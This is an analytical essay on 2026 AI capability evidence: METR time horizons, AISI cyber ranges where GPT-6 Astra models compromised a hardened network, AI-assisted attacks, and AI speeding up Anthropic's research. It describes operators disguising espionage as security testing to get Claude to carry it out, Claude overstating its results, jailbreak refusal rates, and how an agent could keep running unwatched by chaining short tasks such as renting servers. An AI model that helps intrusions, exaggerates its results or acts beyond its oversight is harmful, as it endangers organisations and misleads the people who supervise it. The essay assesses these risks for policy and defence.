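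The claim that real-world progress is slow depends heavily on the success rate one chooses. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13 to 35 percent. One can take a typical length for each group (2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale) and draw METR's curve through the two points for each month:

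| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness, *b* | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. The estimate is rough because it uses only two data points per month, and the 80 percent values are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than any in these two groups. But the result fits Naam's finding and suggests that OpenAI's agents became much more likely to finish long research tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

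The mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers probably give their agents harder work after seeing them improve. That would make progress look slower than it was.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of work inside an AI company. He also claims that real capability is growing far more slowly than the benchmark suggests. This claim is better supported for work that AI systems must do reliably than for work where they succeed about half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, but people disagree about what the difference means.

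### Is half the time good enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects to the reaction to METR's result for Mythos Preview. He calls a 50 percent success rate a low bar and writes that a graph based on it does not measure reliable performance. He also disputes that Mythos had outgrown METR's task suite, arguing that it would have plenty of room to improve if METR required 80 or 95 percent.

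The figures support his claim about the size of the difference. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon at four hours, while its 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours. The curve calculated above gives Opus 4.5 a 95 percent horizon of about two minutes.

METR replies that the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate from a lower starting point. It doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If 2 tasks in 100 are impossible to pass, no model can score 99 percent. Extending the curve to 99 percent isn't a reliable alternative, because the horizon it gives for Opus 4.5, about seven seconds, reflects the formula more than the model's ability.

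This is a good defence of the measurement, but METR's expectation about higher reliability is less well supported. OpenAI's internal figures suggest that the two horizons can grow at very different rates on real work.

How much the low bar matters also depends on the consequences of failure. An agent that fails half the time is too unreliable for an accountant to trust with a client's tax return, but it might be very useful to a criminal trying to break into any of a hundred companies.

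### Tidy tasks and an untidy world

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or threaten human lives. His main complaint is that the tasks are contrived, and he quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Software can score all the tasks, so they leave less room for value judgements. None involves competing or coordinating with other agents. Few require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise a mistake.

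METR accepts much of this. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, most of which involve other people and goals that no program can score.

Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people and drew them from too narrow a group. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports part of that criticism. It carried the uncertainty about human times through to the final results and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR ignores failed human attempts. Including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent,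 because tasks that some people fail are harder than the successful times alone indicate.

The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the trend.

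Witkin's conclusion is too strong. The benchmark tracks a real improvement in something agents could not do a few years ago, and OpenAI's staff also see an improvement on untidy work, though at a lower level. But the errors in the hour estimates are too large to justify planning around a particular model having a horizon of 12 hours rather than 6 or 24.

### Acting with nobody watching

An agent with a long horizon can often reach a clear goal on a computer without a person supplying the steps. Agents work several times faster than people, so someone who checks on one at the end of the day may have to review actions that would have taken a person several days. If some of those actions were harmful and hard to undo, the review would come too late.

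An agent that succeeds in METR's tests may still be unable to sustain itself outside them. METR gives it a working computer, the right tools, a well-specified goal and permission to act. An agent on its own would have to obtain computers and money, deal with people who might refuse or report it, and notice when its situation had changed. Its opponents would also adapt. In a test, an agent can often crash a program, read the error and try again, but one conspicuous mistake on someone else's network could get it shut out.

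The horizon may, however, understate how long an agent could keep going, because a month of activity can be made up of short tasks. Renting a server, copying files to it and paying the bill are all short jobs, and an agent that keeps notes could do them one after another and repeat those that fail. A system with a horizon of a few hours might therefore keep up a routine for weeks, even if it could not carry out a complicated plan over the same period.

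The agents OpenAI uses internally still need much more help with some tasks than with others. They succeed on their own 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, 35 percent when launching them, and 25 percent when writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents need close supervision partly because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

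METR's figures should therefore apply best to work where success is obvious and failed attempts have few consequences. Some hacking fits that description much better than office work or research does. The UK's AISI measures time horizons for hacking tasks separately.

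## Can AI systems break into defended networks?

AISI found that the time horizon for reliable hacking without human help was doubling about every five months, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. At that rate, it grows just over fivefold a year. AISI made the estimate before OpenAI's Astra models came out. A time horizon also doesn't show whether an agent can break into a defended network. To test that, AISI builds simulated networks and lets models attack them.

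### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose an intruder wants the design files of an engineering firm. They first need a way in, such as a faulty program on a machine reachable from the internet or a password that an employee gave away. This usually gets them only an ordinary user's rights on one computer. They then try to gain privileges, meaning the rights of an administrator, and to move between machines until they find one that holds the files. They often have to repeat these two stages several times. The last stage is reaching the goal, which here means copying the files out of the network before anyone intervenes.

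The firm can make every stage of an attack harder by installing updates promptly, giving each account only the access it needs and encrypting internal traffic. Security specialists call this hardening. The firm can also have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches the network for suspicious activity and can cut off a machine that behaves strangely. Hardening is much easier to reproduce in a test than a good SOC, so the tests so far are better evidence about unmonitored networks than about monitored ones.

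The simplest tests are isolated puzzles, like those in Palisade's contests, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text on a system with a deliberate weakness. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represent defensive monitoring poorly. In other tests, the agent must find a flaw in software that people actually use, or turn a known flaw into a working exploit. These tests cover a skill that helps an intruder get in or gain privileges, but not a whole intrusion. A cyber range tests a whole intrusion, in which the agent has to plan a route through a network and recover when an attempt fails.

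### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Its first version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be due to chance. Even if it was real, a gain of about two percentage points in the success rate on each of the 32 steps could explain it.

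The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This range simulates an industrial control system. Such systems run physical equipment, so an intruder who takes one over may be able to do more than steal data.

After the first success on The Last Ones, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

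### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy as a harder test. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists some of the protections. The corporate, management and research systems manage their accounts separately, administrators have a dedicated machine for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software guards individual computers.

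Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find, so its designers did not know in advance how, or whether, an agent could get through. The agent started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details and no guidance beyond its goal. That goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, which it had to prove by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password.

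AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure problem. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but if the runs were independent, its true success rate under these conditions could be as low as about 78 percent (at 95 percent confidence). That is still far above the 30 percent that Mythos Preview first achieved on an easier range.

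The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, the lower budget in its earlier comparison, most would probably have failed.

AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. The agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. This suggests that the agents did more than run through a list of familiar attacks, which would have been much less worrying.

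### Why the result is weaker than it sounds

A misconfigured router on the range accidentally let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The agents still had no login details, but AISI describes their starting point as one of assumed compromise, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore much better evidence about gaining privileges and moving between machines than about finding a way in. The router error can't fully explain the agents' success, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the range. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the range's next version and to test agents starting both outside and inside the network.

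Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security operations center (SOC), and no person or AI system responded to alarms while the agents worked. A typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 hours, which at many companies would have given a competent team a good chance of noticing something. AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network.

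Some technical conditions also favoured the attackers. AISI had to turn off several Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. The simulated systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a customer using the public version should get much less help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) notes that AISI tested a pre-release version of that model between 10 and 13 November.

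The network was unusual in ways that could make the result misleading in either direction. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, so the test didn't cover the cloud-based login and security defences that most organisations now depend on. But it also had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old equipment that real networks accumulate. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that it may be more secure than many live company networks.

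AISI describes its findings as a lower bound, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the agent could all improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is arguably the more likely form of misuse in the near future.

### The tests behind the Critical rating

OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity three months earlier, mostly because of what the model could do to real software. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

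Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The newer flaws may have been harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. But the 100 percent score is weak evidence of how Astra handles flaws it has not seen before. Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, another test of exploit-writing.

During testing on the new version of ExploitBench, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an attack. This is stronger evidence of skill than either score, because the model could not have memorized flaws that nobody had reported.

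OpenAI then had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective isolation and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. An intruder with both attacks would have a way into a computer and a way to gain privileges, although OpenAI doesn't report that Astra combined the two.

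One browser and one operating system fall short of the "many" hardened critical systems in the first part of OpenAI's threshold. The threshold also requires the model to work without human intervention, but OpenAI calls these assessments expert-led and doesn't explain how much the experts contributed. OpenAI may have had more evidence that it didn't publish. But meeting either part is enough for the rating, and Zero Energy is a fairly direct test of the second part, novel attacks on hardened targets. AISI says its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The rating was therefore better supported in December than when OpenAI announced it.

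### What Astra could not do

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, CyScenarioBench tests multi-stage operations, and the Atomic Challenges are 22 smaller tasks in three areas.

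| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular graded the challenges by expected difficulty, but Astra did better on the Hard ones than on the Medium ones. The labels are apparently a poor guide to what AI systems find difficult, so the score of zero on Elite challenges may be weaker evidence than it seems of how much AI systems still need to improve.

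The flaws Astra found along the way included one in the latest release of a widely used database program. An attacker who could reach such a database over a network could have used the flaw to run commands and access the database's data. Another flaw was in a common browser's code engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's protective isolation for that challenge. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get out of the browser.

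Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This may not contradict OpenAI's account of breaking a hardened browser and operating system, because the two companies tested different targets and neither published a definition of "hardened".

The most reassuring figure in the table is for evasion, the ability to avoid detection. It barely changed between the two models, while almost everything else improved. The figure comes from only part of a set of 22 tasks, so it could miss a real improvement. But Zero Energy did not test evasion, so there is no good evidence that Astra could beat both a hardened network and an alert team defending it.

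### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported case of cyber espionage carried out largely by AI. It said that GTG-1002, its label for a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Its operators had presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing.

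Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the human share included choosing targets and deciding when to go further, and because someone first had to build the scaffold.

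Outside specialists doubted parts of this account. Some, quoted by Ars Technica, found it hard to believe that the attackers were getting so much more out of the models than ordinary users could, and compared Claude's role with that of automated hacking tools that had existed for years. Others complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let defenders check the story or look for the same intruders. Anthropic sells the model, including for defence, so it had some interest in a dramatic account. But it also reported that Claude had overstated its findings and claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work. Such mistakes make it less likely that this kind of operation could have run without people checking the results.

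### Attacks in 2026

Since then AI has become a more routine part of attacks. Google disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI, according to Expert Insights. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Organisations in several sectors reported "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds that connect a model to conventional hacking tools. In some of these incidents the attackers took services offline or compromised systems they could use for further attacks.

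The NCSC also found that the tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that the weaknesses under attack were not new and ordinary criminals could already do everything the tools allowed. These findings fit the forecast in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

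The most prominent recent case is an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which announced on 27 November that some of its online services were disrupted. Three days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. At that point, the government had found no evidence of lost customer data. It has not said who was responsible or which tools they used. Until the investigation is finished, the attack is weak evidence about what AI can do.

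Attackers have little need for the most advanced abilities while simpler ones work. According to the NCSC's annual report, cited in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote services. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year and considered 80 of them nationally significant. These figures end just before the rise that the NCSC has since described, so its next annual report should be a better guide to the effect of AI.

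Models still show much greater capability in tests than investigators have found in real attacks. Developers' safeguards explain part of this difference. An attacker with a new exploit may also be harder to catch, and investigators often cannot tell whether AI helped write the exploit, so reported cases probably underrepresent the most capable attacks.

### Open-weight models and the end of the head start

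OpenAI's safeguards improved along with its models. In tests that tried to bypass the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made eight independent attempts would still have a slightly better than even chance of getting through. OpenAI adds filters on top of the model's own refusals, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and looks for abuse across several conversations. These measures matter a lot because they can stop an attacker who keeps trying.

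A developer cannot apply any of this to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026, so on that estimate a comparable open model would appear in early 2027. The NCSC says more cautiously that such abilities will likely become available during 2027.

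Once such a model is available, AISI's results with safeguards off will better reflect what anyone with enough computing power could do. Running the model cost a median of $168 per success, which would deter few criminals, though they would still have to find targets, get in and avoid being caught.

### Who gains more

Defenders may gain more from AI agents than attackers do, partly because they have better access. A company can give an agent its source code and full permission to search its systems openly for flaws, while an outsider has to work with much less information. Once the maker of a widely used program fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected from it. Makers can also search a new version before they release it, and if the models find most of the serious flaws then, attackers with the same models should have fewer left to find.

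Developers can also give defenders a head start. OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers and plans to expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work.

There is some evidence that this works in practice. Chichester of the NCSC told Expert Insights that the government was using frontier models to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial of frontier models in cyber defence across the British government. AISI used models and coding agents to find faulty settings in its own cloud systems, which it says materially improved their security. However, the methods that needed more human work gave the clearest results, so even a defender with full access needed skilled people's time. AISI and the NCSC have also set out three broader uses in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for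 cyber defence*: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine, and publishing the repair alerts attackers to the flaw. If attackers need ten days to build a working exploit after a flaw becomes public, and a company takes seven days to install the update, the company is safe from that exploit. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for six days each time.

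GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, also said in an interview published by BCS that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation was already shrinking, and that AI is highly likely to shrink it further. The problem is worse in utilities, transport and healthcare, where many control systems are old and were not designed with security in mind. Operators often cannot update these systems quickly, and sometimes cannot update them at all. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

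The NCSC's response to the Zero Energy test, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), treats the result as a warning to all organisations. Haigh writes that it does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations centre. But he considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks on their own, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. He expects such attacks would probably be detectable, but this helps only organisations that monitor their networks and can respond in time.

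Haigh advises organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet, fix flaws within hours rather than days, and monitor continuously for signs of intrusion. He also tells them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He acknowledges that only the urgency of these security measures is new.

Defenders will probably gain more than attackers in software whose makers search it for flaws with the best models and whose users install updates automatically. That is much less likely for a hospital or water company with old equipment, few security staff and no access to the restricted models. The GCHQ interview calls the resulting divide between organisations the biggest emerging risk. The NCSC advises organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing system that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and until then to assume that an intruder may already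 be inside.

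## Can AI systems do AI research, and does that speed up AI progress?

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and many safeguards take at least that long. A developer may need months to test a new model properly, and a hospital may need years to replace its old equipment. If AI progress became twice as fast, models would make ten months' progress at the old pace in the five months testers spent building a new range.

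Of the four abilities, AI research is the most likely to speed up AI progress, because it is the only one that can improve the others. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated AI research produces, within months, progress that would take many years at the current rate.

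Research in other fields can be dangerous too, but a new explosive doesn't make the chemist who found it any faster.

The same agents can do safety research, such as looking for ways to detect a deceptive model. This could offset part of the danger, but it does not speed up safeguards that depend on other work, such as a water company installing software updates.

### The parts of a research project

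Suppose a laboratory wants its models to make fewer mistakes on long tasks. Someone first has to choose a question, such as whether models learn more from examples in which an agent recovers from an error than from flawless examples. Someone then has to design an experiment, such as training two models that differ only in their training examples and giving both the same unseen test. The engineering work is writing the code that prepares the examples, trains the models and scores them. Someone also has to run the experiment by starting the jobs on a computing cluster and restarting them when they crash. Finally, if one model scores two points higher, someone has to judge whether the cause is the new method, chance or a mistake in the data.

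AI agents are best at the engineering part of AI research. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. Anthropic reported these figures itself, without an audit. The speed test is also scored by a single number, and AI training works particularly well on such tasks.

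Agents are less reliable at running experiments, as OpenAI's figures for launching and monitoring training runs showed. In METR's tests of judgement, even the best models were only borderline at designing new evaluations. People still choose most of the questions, but AI has made a bad choice cheaper. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which work, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

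Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished conference papers, so the models could not have memorized the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases is a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, the results fit the pattern in METR's tests, where models do well until a task requires deciding what is worth doing or believing.

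Developers' own estimates of AI's contribution are higher. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and that full automation could be near by the end of that year. This is a lot to infer from six months of ratings, especially since Anthropic probably gave Claude the easiest work first.

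OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction seems to matter a lot, since a month later OpenAI's agents completed only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own. The company aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

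### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

None of these figures measures whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. METR examined that question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR's analysis took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on staffing, computing power, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on records and on what staff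 told it.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team disagreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely because research tends to bring diminishing returns and much of AI progress depends on adding computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

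The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Much of this depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher than the earlier 1.7, published with the model Haiku 5.5, because it includes the newer models. Someone who followed only Anthropic's product releases would therefore have seen less acceleration, and later.

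### How solid is the figure of 1.9?

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Rodriguez writes that almost every version of the analysis still gave an estimate near two. Both can be true if the extreme values are rare, but the interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

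The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different objection, which Rodriguez considers the strongest she has seen. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose a company's scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and one big run adds an extra 9 points. After a year the scores would be 19 points higher, so progress would seem 1.9 times as fast, although the underlying pace had not changed. After another ordinary year, the gain would be 29 points over two years, or 1.45 times the old pace. Ord finds that, after allowing for such a jump, Anthropic's scores show a speed-up of only about 1.4 times.

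Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* offers a similar explanation for the jump in scores with Mythos Preview, and suggests that later models might return to a slower pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it considers a lasting change more plausible now that it has seen the newer models. Three models in a few months are useful but limited evidence. If Ord is right, the measured speed-up should shrink as more models come out.

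*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. This matches Ord's figure, but for a different reason. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their real ability because the company tuned them less to benchmarks than its rivals did. Or Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025 and then caught up. In the second case, part of the acceleration would be catch-up, which is much less worrying than a self-reinforcing speed-up. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced.

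The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate could be too high. METR also lists reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. This judgement is subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

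If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI has added 0.8 times the old pace. Without AI, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI is making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2), not twice as fast.

Rodriguez finds it telling that the acceleration began in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because METR itself thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Epoch AI has also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, drove an earlier acceleration across the field. So a new technique can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research.

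The interviews suggest how AI might be helping. Researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and they now try far more of them. METR heard that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

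### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they estimated in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Staff voted by emoji, with little thought. People may also count work they would not otherwise have done. A researcher who tries twelve ideas in the time it used to take to try one may feel twelve times as productive, even if eleven were not worth trying.

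METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few participants, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

An earlier claim that Mythos made employees four times as productive met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter reading of such a figure. If AI quadruples productivity, Anthropic should be equally happy to have no AI and instead have a technical staff that does four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. Employees who write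 code four times as fast could honestly report a fourfold gain, even if their overall gain fell far short of this standard.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. METR writes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

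McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to progress faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding the evidence from everyone outside the company except METR, since a regulator or a second evaluator could read it in confidence.

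The redactions also make objections to the benchmark figures less decisive than usual. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, points out that the scores were the main evidence METR was allowed to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

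### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. It had become less confident about this because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models, according to Benzinga (2026).

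The private version of the report was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Judging from the later report on October, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

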